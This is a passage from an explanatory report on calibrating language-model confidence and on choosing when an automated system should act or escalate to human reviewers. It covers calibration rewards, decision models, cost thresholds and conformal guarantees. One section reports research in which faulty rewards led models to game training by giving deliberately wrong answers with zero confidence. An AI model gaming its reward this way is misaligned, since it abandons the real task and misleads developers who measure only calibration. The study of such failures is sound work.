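Without a penalty, the system gets its best score by deciding every claim. With a target of 0.75, it scores higher by leaving 400 claims undecided. But the penalty helps only a system that can tell strong claims from weak ones. A system that gave every claim a confidence of 0.80 would still decide all 1,000 and score 200.

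### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer can also make stated confidence part of the training reward. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the squared error from the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 costs 0.81 points and one with a confidence of 0.1 costs only 0.01.

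The Brier score is proper, so for any given answer the model earns most on average by reporting its true chance of being right, p. Its expected reward is then

p − [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the right reply to a customer has a 0.7 chance of being "covered" and a 0.3 chance of being "not covered". Answering "covered" scores 0.49 on average, and answering "not covered" scores 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0.

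Without the correctness term, the reward would be only −(q − z)², and the model could get a perfect score by always giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. That answer would earn 0, while an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.7 would earn −0.21 on average.

The calibration penalty must also be bounded. If a model reports its true chance p of being right, its expected correctness reward is p and its expected squared penalty is p(1 − p), so an increase in p never raises the penalty by more than the reward. A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it has no upper limit. For an answer with a 0.01 chance of being right, the expected logarithmic penalty is 0.056, more than five times the expected correctness reward, so an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, would score higher. A larger correctness reward would only move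 the problem to answers with an even smaller chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score works if the correctness reward is large enough.

RLCR's reward can also be derived from the guessing penalty. Suppose the model takes the quiz at every target t from 0 to 1 and answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t. If each quiz has a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

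∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong answer loses

∫₀^q 2t dt = q²

These are the two RLCR rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that other positive weightings also reward both accuracy and honest confidence. A calibration reward and a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers are therefore two versions of the same idea.

### Results before and after

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. In a separate run, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Lee and Lee later applied RLCR to three models and tested them on a wider set of mathematics problems that included competition questions.

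| Model and training data | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE on similar tasks, RLCR | ECE on other tasks, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading questions (Damani and colleagues) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
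| Llama-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.29 | 0.28 |

RLCR had a lower ECE than correctness-only training in every comparison. In the first row, it also raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so the confidence scores helped somewhat in finding errors. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a constant confidence of 62.1%, so most of the improvement came from no longer claiming near-certainty, and less from telling right answers from wrong ones.

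Damani and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, but Lee and Lee found that it left Llama-8B seven points less accurate than correctness-only training did. The theory shows which answers earn the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a small model will learn to produce them.

RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, which makes replies longer. Removing the analysis cut the average reply to a HotpotQA question from 249 tokens to 113 and raised the ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding a similar analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement in calibration, and prompting a model to consider its doubts is a poor substitute.

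A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and train a second one to judge its answers, as Pinocchio's developers did. In the HotpotQA test, such a judge had an ECE of 0.07 on similar tasks and 0.24 on other tasks, close to RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. Using a judge preserves the first model's accuracy but requires running a second model. An insurer that buys a closed model can use a judge but not RLCR, because RLCR changes the model itself.

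### Rewards that teach a model to fail

Tan and colleagues tested the effects of a badly designed reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions like those in the RLCR study, with some of the source paragraphs removed, and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
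| Correctness with twice the squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the squared penalty changes the expected reward for an honest answer from p² to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model then gets a higher expected reward by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones. By the end of training, models trained with faulty rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

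A developer could easily miss this failure, because the doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. Measuring calibration alone would not reveal it either, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. One reward that met all the theoretical conditions also reduced accuracy on the second set, from 53% to 33% on its easy problems, so developers need to check accuracy even when a reward meets those conditions.

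Rewards that all favour honest confidence can still train models to err in different directions. Some penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In most of the tests by Tan and colleagues, which covered three small models, the rewards that were more lenient on overconfidence produced more overconfident models. A developer can therefore choose which way a model is likely to err. Grading also affects confidence, because a program that rejects correct answers will train the model to be too cautious.

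### Trained calibration on new tasks

RLCR reduced overconfidence on tasks unlike its training data, but ECE on those tasks was still large, at 0.20 to 0.28. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model trained with RLCR may still assign high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

*RL-ARC*, the follow-up by Lee and Lee, asks the model for a second confidence score, this one for its reasoning. The reward falls if the two scores differ when the answer is right, or if confidence in the reasoning is high when the answer is wrong. This reduced the ECE on other tasks to between 0.16 and 0.19 for the three models and recovered some of the accuracy that RLCR had lost. Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics was 56.7%, compared with 52.1% for RLCR.

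Part of this improvement may be a general lowering of confidence, because the extra penalties give models a reason to understate their confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 1, for example, an answer with a 0.5 chance of being right would get the highest expected reward with a stated confidence of 0.4. Lowering confidence in general helps while models are overconfident, but it wouldn't help them find their errors on a new task. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC on other tasks was 0.54 with either method, barely above chance. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

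Lee and Lee also tested a method based on the quiz with penalties. On other tasks, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.31 with this method and 0.34 before any reinforcement learning.

The "other tasks" in these studies were still questions with short answers that a program could check, such as trivia, science and mathematics. The researchers did not test whether a model's trained confidence stays calibrated when it writes a long letter to a customer or works as an agent with outside tools. An insurer that buys a model trained this way would still have to measure its calibration on insurance claims.

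*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to cases with several plausible answers. The model lists answers and gives each a confidence. For the swollen floor, it might report a burst pipe at 0.5 and a slow leak at 0.4, which would give the clerk more information than a single answer at 0.5. On medical cases, the method found more of the accepted diagnoses than three separate attempts by an ordinary RLCR model, using less than half the text. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model.

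### Models that return probabilities instead of text

A model can sort claims without writing text. In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, which reads a document and a list of questions and returns a probability for each permitted answer. It can choose among up to 255 options, rate something on a scale or answer yes or no. The company's launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) points out that TypeSafe has not published the reward, the training data or the architecture. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the method resembles RLCR. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists rival products from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI.

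The broadest independent test is by Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, who ran version 1.13 on 37 public datasets. Its calibration depended on the type of question:

- When Jev chose one option from a list, its ECE was 0.028 over 279,925 answers. It was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, most of all where its accuracy was low. On one that asked for the emotion in a short text, accuracy was 58.5% and the ECE was 0.279.
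- On single yes/no questions, it was slightly too cautious about "yes". Its average probability was 46.5%, and the true share was 51.8%.
- When it checked many possible labels for the same text, its average probability of "yes" was 20.9%, and only 4.1% of the labels applied.

They also took the option probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open-weight model, on the same requests. Averaged over 33 datasets, the ECE was 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen. Jev was more accurate on most datasets, but its special training gave it no advantage in calibration on this average. Its results on older public tests may also be inflated, because it did suspiciously well on calculation questions from one of them and may have seen those questions in training.

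*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by generating new questions whose answers follow from stated rules. In the main tests, Jev was underconfident on every question, whereas Deußer and colleagues found overconfidence for most choices from a list. Jev's confidence scores still separated its correct answers from its errors at least as well as those of any other model of this type. But rewording the rule for a ticket's priority changed its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed a fact that decided between two priority levels, Jev gave one level an average probability of 0.89, although both fitted equally well. An insurer would want a probability near 0.5 in such a case, so that the claim goes to a clerk.

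Underconfidence can also lead to bad decisions. One test treated missing a phishing email as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the best policy was to flag any email with more than a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being phishing. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher probability than that. Software that followed its probabilities would have flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of them legitimate.

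*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues that no single model can be calibrated for every customer. Suppose two insurers send Jev identical claims with identical instructions. Of these claims, 5% are fraudulent at one insurer and 20% at the other. Jev returns the same probability to both, and that probability must be wrong for at least one of them. An insurer could reduce the problem by describing its customers in the request, but the model would have to use that information correctly.

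Measurements on related tasks support the argument. *MedJev* (2026) evaluates a medical model of this type that had an ECE of 0.028 to 0.063 on exam questions. When the model predicted whether patients would die in hospital, it gave death an average probability of 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) changed how common each class was in the test data. Jev's ECE on a hate-speech dataset was then 0.271. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.100.

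Recalibration has the same limit. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) built a model of this type to sort legal documents. A temperature fitted on invented documents reduced the ECE from 0.188 to 0.033 on similar documents, but made the probabilities worse on public datasets. The insurer should therefore fit its correction to its own claims.

Jev 1.14, a newer version, had an average ECE of 0.045 in *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), which tests models on images as well as text. That was the lowest among the models compared, but this result doesn't show whether the problems with wording and missing facts remain.

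### What developers report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that overconfidence persists partly because developers train for what they measure, and few of them measure calibration. None of the nine model reports they reviewed gave a calibration figure, though the review did not include later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. TypeSafe advertises calibrated probabilities but, according to Tang and Zheng, doesn't publish results on public benchmarks. It compares Jev with the average answer of two leading language models, which can themselves be wrong.

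Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every leaderboard add a column for calibration and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. This would take little work for most current benchmarks, which already record whether each answer is right and only need to add a confidence score. It would also give developers a reason to check whether a new round of training has made calibration worse. An insurer would still need its own test, because a single published average can hide large differences between tasks. In the tests by Deußer and colleagues, the same version of Jev had an ECE of 0.003 when identifying languages and 0.279 when identifying emotions.

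## When to act and when to escalate

An insurer with a usable confidence score still has to decide how low the score must be before a claim goes to a clerk. The right threshold depends on what mistakes and reviews cost, so two insurers with the same model can reasonably choose different ones.

### The cost rule

Let c_w be the cost of a wrong action and c_l the smaller cost of a review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If a decision has probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while escalating it costs c_l. Escalation is cheaper when

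(1 − p) × c_w > c_l

which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the confidence threshold for acting is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold is 90%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that any other threshold has a higher expected cost when the confidence scores are calibrated.

The rule goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities, only that they fall on the correct side of the threshold, so calibration matters most near it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

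Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, an escalated case costs c_l for the review plus h × c_w for the errors the reviewer makes. Escalation is then cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_w > c_l + h × c_w

which gives

p < 1 − h − c_l / c_w

If an error costs four times as much as a review, a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time lowers the threshold from 75% to 65%. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives the more general result that it is best to pass a case to a second decision-maker when the gain in the probability of a correct answer exceeds the cost of asking. Here the gain is (1 − h) − p and the cost, measured in errors, is c_l / c_w.

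Suppose the insurer pays £10 for a review and loses £40 on a wrong decision. Of the 1,000 claims in the first example, 600 had a score of 0.95, 200 had 0.65 and 200 had 0.50. The table shows the daily cost of four policies for these claims.

| Claims escalated | Clerks always right | Clerks wrong 5% of the time | Clerks wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £8,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
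| The 200 scored 0.50 | £6,000 | £6,400 | £6,800 |
| The 400 scored 0.65 or lower | £5,200 | £6,000 | £6,800 |
| All 1,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 | £14,000 |

If clerks are wrong 5% of the time, the threshold is 70%, and the insurer should escalate both lower groups. At a 10% error rate, the middle group is exactly at the threshold, and the insurer gains nothing by reviewing it. At 30%, the threshold would be 45%, and the insurer would do better to review no claims. The insurer therefore has to measure its clerks' error rate on the claims they actually receive, and that rate may change with what the system shows them.

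The formula also assumes that the scores are right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, warns against applying Chow's rule to scores that are only estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a model overstates every probability by 0.15, a nominal threshold of 0.75 works like one of 0.60. The insurer's 200 claims with a true probability of 0.65 would then score 0.80, and all 70 errors among them would reach customers.

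A single threshold can also be too crude. A wrong approval might cost the insurer £40, while a wrong rejection costs £200 in complaints and legal fees. If a review costs £10 and the clerks are reliable, approvals would need a confidence of 0.75 and rejections 0.95. Brom and Weigang (2026) describe such per-class thresholds in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* and note that each one is based on fewer labelled examples.

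### Error against coverage

Many organisations can't put a price on an error but can say how many errors they would tolerate. They can choose a threshold from a curve that plots coverage against the share of the system's own decisions that are wrong, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the selective risk. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises the selective risk too.

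| Lowest score the system acts on | Coverage | Wrong among automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 20% |

A score that ranked claims at random would give a flat line at 20%. The better the ranking, the further the curve drops below that line at low coverage.

The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises the trade-off between error and coverage in one number. It is calculated by sorting the outputs from most to least confident, finding the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging those rates. If a model gives four answers and only the least confident is wrong, the rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the area is 0.06. If only the third is wrong, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area is 0.15. Luo and colleagues train language models on this quantity directly. The higher an answer's confidence ranks in the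 batch, the larger the reward if it is right and the penalty if it is wrong. They report a better trade-off than with RLCR, the calibration reward, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can have very different curves. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would have needed about a third more reviews.

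There is a limit to how little an operator can escalate. If a system is wrong at rate μ and the operator wants a rate of at most α among automatic decisions, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that it must escalate at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its cases. For the insurer, with μ = 20% and α = 5%, the minimum is 15.8%. An ideal score would place 158 wrong decisions at the bottom of the ranking, leaving 42 errors among the other 842. The insurer's actual score requires 400 escalations to reach 5%, so better ranking could save it up to 242 reviews a day, but no score could save more.

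When a model is weak, even a good confidence score leaves little to automate. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured what share of questions about financial charts and documents their models could answer automatically within an error budget. With a strict 5% budget, the share was close to zero. They conclude that the model's competence sets the upper limit on how much can be automated, and that the confidence score can only lower it.

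The curve also shows how many errors further reviews prevent. Moving from 80% to 60% coverage requires 200 more reviews and, with reliable clerks, prevents 70 errors, or about 3 reviews per error. Reviewing the remaining 600 claims would prevent 30 errors, or 20 reviews per error. Brom and Weigang suggest presenting the choice this way because a manager can then ask whether preventing one error is worth 20 reviews.

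### When there are too few reviewers

The cost rule may send the clerks more claims than they can handle. If they have time for only 200 reviews, the insurer should choose the claims on which a review saves most. The expected saving, before the cost of the review, is

(1 − h − p) × c_w

If all errors are equally serious and the clerks are equally good on all claims, this means taking the claims with the lowest scores first, so good discrimination is enough.

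When errors have unequal costs, the order in which clerks should review claims changes. If the clerks are wrong 5% of the time, reviewing a claim with a score of 0.65 and a £40 error cost saves £12 on average, while reviewing one with a score of 0.90 and a £1,000 error cost saves £50. The second claim should go to a clerk first, even though the model is more confident about it. The insurer now uses the scores to calculate expected savings, so it needs calibrated scores as well as a good ranking.

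### Escalating where the person does better

So far we have assumed that clerks have the same error rate on every claim. In practice, a clerk may be excellent on policy wording but no better than the system on ambiguous photographs. Learning-to-defer methods account for this by comparing the system's chance of being right with the person's on the same case.

Suppose again that a review costs a quarter as much as an error. A review is then justified only if the clerk raises the chance of a right decision by more than 0.25.

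| Claim | System right | Clerk right | Gain | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car repair with an unusual part | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Policy clause introduced last month | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Swollen floor, cause unclear | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | No |

No threshold on the system's confidence can produce this result, because the floor claim has the same score as the clause claim and a lower score than the car repair. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes the aim as deferring when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert, which is narrower than deferring on every ambiguous case.

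Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier with one extra option, "defer", alongside the ordinary classes. For each past case, the training loss is

−log P(correct class) − m × log P(defer)

where m is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 if not. The classifier thus learns to put probability on "defer" for the kinds of case that experts tend to get right. With unlimited data, the best solution is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be correct than the classifier. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) calls this a generalised version of Chow's rule, in which the expert's accuracy on each case replaces a fixed cost of rejection.

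The same comparison works for a whole team. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that the best policy is to find the expert most likely to be right on the case and defer to that expert if the classifier is less likely to be right. For example, an insurer could send water damage claims to a former plumber and disputed clauses to a lawyer.

These methods need records of both the clerks' decisions on past claims and the correct outcomes, and many organisations keep only one or the other. The records also go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) treats the expert's reliability as dependent on time, so the right decision for the same claim can change between Monday morning and Friday evening. An insurer without these records could start with a rough version by measuring its clerks' error rate for each type of claim.

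### Passing cases to a stronger model

In a cascade, a case that the first model is unsure about goes to a stronger, more expensive model before it goes to a person. Suppose an error costs £40, and a second model costs £1 per claim and is right on 80% of the claims that the first model scored 0.65. The second model is worth using if it raises accuracy by more than 1/40, or 0.025, and here it raises accuracy by 0.15. On 200 such claims, it would cost £200 and prevent 30 errors that would have cost £1,200.

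That calculation depends on the second model being better than the first on the cases it receives. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes a cascade in which the second model was no better on those cases. The system helps salespeople revise price quotes for business customers. A fast model decides first, a slower model that reasons in text takes the cases the fast one is unsure about, and a salesperson handles the rest. Liu and Du tested it on 1,512 simulated decisions, with thresholds meant to keep errors below 10%.

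The slower model had to reach a confidence of 0.997 before its decisions met that target, and it settled only 1.5% of the decisions about whether to commit to a quote. It chose the same option as the fast model in all 53 sampled decisions that the fast model had made alone. Using the slower model for every decision would raise the median time per decision from 2.7 to 47 seconds. Liu and Du conclude that the assistant could skip this stage and use the slower model only for writing. The outcome often depended on the next day's costs, which neither model could know, so their result may not apply to tasks where more reasoning helps.

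### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An insurer that wants at most 5% errors among automatic decisions has to pick a score threshold using a limited number of labelled claims. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) distinguishes two simple ways to do it. A "naive" policy treats the scores as calibrated and derives the threshold directly from the target, so it fails if the scores are miscalibrated. An "empirical" policy picks a threshold that met the target on the labelled claims. It tends to select thresholds that did so partly by luck, and Brom and Weigang estimate that such a threshold will meet the target on new data only about half the time.

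Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds for any model and any sample size. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. Instead of a single answer, it produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The insurer would proceed as follows:

1. Collect labelled claims that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
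2. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct decision. A high value means the model was surprised.
3. Sort the values and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new claim, include every decision with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

A claim with probabilities of 0.80 for "approve" and 0.20 for "reject" gets the set {approve}, so the insurer can approve it. A claim with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 gets the set {approve, reject} and goes to a clerk.

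The 90% coverage rate applies to all claims, including those that go to clerks. A set with both decisions can't be wrong, so all the misses fall on the claims the insurer acts on. If it acts on 60% of claims, as many as 10 in every 60 automatic decisions could be wrong, or about 17%, compared with the 10% a manager might expect.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other kinds of loss. The insurer can count a loss of 1 when the system acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only reduce this loss. With n labelled claims, the insurer chooses the lowest threshold for which

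(wrong automatic decisions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the next claim as an error. Suppose the insurer has 999 labelled claims and wants to act wrongly on at most 3% of all claims.

| Threshold | Automatic decisions | Wrong among them | (Wrong + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 480 | 19 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 29 | 0.030 |
| 0.85 | 680 | 44 | 0.045 |

It would choose 0.90. The probability that the system acts wrongly on the next claim is then at most 3%, averaged over all the samples of labelled claims the insurer might have drawn.

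#### Errors among automatic decisions only

This method can't guarantee the insurer's original target, which concerned the error rate among automatic decisions, because that rate can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. If the system is wrong on 8 of its 100 most confident decisions and on 22 of the next 500, lowering the threshold to include them cuts the rate from 8% to 5%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that each correct answer admitted reduces the rate and each incorrect one raises it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their algorithm can miss its target by any amount when the loss can move in both directions like this.

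Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, had already published a method that avoids the problem by testing thresholds one at a time. A version for a promise of 95% accuracy works like this:

1. List the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest before looking at the results, leaving out any with too few claims to pass.
2. At each threshold, count the labelled claims the system would act on and the errors among them. Calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true accuracy were only 95%.
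3. If that probability is 5% or less, certify the threshold and try the next one down. Stop at the first failure.
4. Use the lowest certified threshold.

The chosen threshold will meet the promised accuracy in at least 95% of the samples the insurer might draw. With 30 errors in 600 automatic decisions, the observed accuracy is exactly 95%, but the threshold fails the test because a system with a true accuracy of 95% would do at least that well about half the time. With 20 errors, that probability is about 3%, and the threshold passes. Even with no errors, the insurer needs at least 59 labelled claims above the threshold, because 59 is the smallest number for which a system with 95% accuracy would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors (0.95⁵⁹ < 0.05). A promise of 99% accuracy would require about 300 claims.

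Brom and Weigang compared the two approaches on Jev and Laya, an open-weight model of the same kind. Choosing the threshold by its observed accuracy violated the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, each based on thousands of random samples, while Learn then Test never violated it. However, Learn then Test lowers coverage, and *LEC* (2025) describes guarantees of this strength as often too conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) allows a simpler procedure with a small correction. The correction depends on how far the threshold would move if the operator removed one labelled case. If the largest such move averages five places in the ranking of 1,000 claims, a 95% target becomes a guarantee of about 94%.

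#### Claims that stop resembling the sample

All these guarantees assume that the labelled claims and the live ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If someone shuffled last month's claims with tomorrow's, no statistical test should be able to tell them apart better than chance. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantees no longer apply.

A threshold can fail badly when the inputs differ from the data used to choose it. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev on English requests to guarantee 95% accuracy, then applied it to the same kind of request in 51 other language settings. The guarantee held in 8. Ordinary typing errors were enough to break a guarantee based on clean text. Kotte tested 16 transfers of a threshold to a dataset on which the model's error rate exceeded the target, and 14 missed the target. A method that adjusts the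 threshold after each result failed on the same 14. A stricter monitor, which needs the true outcome of every case, avoided false assurances by certifying none of the 16.

The insurer can respond by choosing its threshold again at regular intervals, using recent claims. In the drift experiments by Brom and Weigang, this kept the promise most often when the change made the model worse.

#### Averages and subgroups

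Even under perfect conditions, the guarantee applies only to the average over all claims. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that a method can meet its target overall while falling short for one group and exceeding it for another. The insurer's 600 high-scoring claims, for example, have a 5% error rate overall but a 15% rate on flood claims, which is offset by greater accuracy on car claims.

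*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports proofs that the guarantee cannot hold for each individual claim without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the simplest method is to set a separate threshold for each, which requires labelled claims from every group. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes this method and extends it to overlapping groups. If no threshold for flood claims passes the test, the clerks will have to review every flood claim.

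### Language models that decide for themselves

An agent often chooses between acting and escalating without an explicit threshold. Whenever it sends a letter or releases a payment without asking, it has in effect decided not to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight language models make this choice. They used four datasets of recorded human decisions and outcomes: whether guests kept or cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loan applications, whether readers judged Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. As a check, they added a fifth dataset of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the models escalated most of those cases.

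Each model first made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The prompt usually included a signal of the prediction's likely accuracy, such as the fact that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Varying the signal revealed the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time, which the paper calls the model's implicit threshold. The last column of the table below, calculated by applying the cost rule in reverse, shows how much more an error would have to cost than a review for that threshold to be right.

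| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right, which no cost ratio justifies. The other thresholds aren't wrong in themselves, because this prompt gave no costs. But if an insurer replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, its agent could start acting on claims it used to escalate, even under the same instructions. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. All eight models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so an operator should repeat the measurement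 on its own model.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the signal and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it then escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. On average, GPT-5-mini's self-estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments. Overconfidence didn't always lead to rash action, since Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and still escalated most of its cases.

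They then tried to get two models to follow the cost rule. The prompt they used set the cost of a wrong answer at four times the cost of escalating, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often each model followed the rule.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
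| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of a review. The trained model made the right choice in 100% of cases on nearly every test, including film ratings, which were not in its training data. Its lowest score was 98.3%, on hotel bookings with costs in dollars.

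Without the signal, the figure fell to about 84% on both datasets. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but invented the accuracy, usually putting it between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model did, because the test included extreme cost ratios. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and any guess between 75% and 85% leads to the right choice. At a ratio of four, where the guess matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

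The fine-tuned model had learned to apply the cost rule but not to judge how likely it was to be right. An insurer therefore has to get that probability elsewhere, such as from recalibrated scores or a separately trained judge. It then doesn't need a language model to apply the rule, because one line of ordinary code can compare the probability with the threshold and will never make an arithmetic mistake.

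### The confident error

A confidence threshold can only catch errors with low scores. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked models to assess their own answers about financial charts, the models gave between 87% and 94% of their wrong answers a confidence above 0.8. The best of the trained probes cut this to between 2% and 12%.

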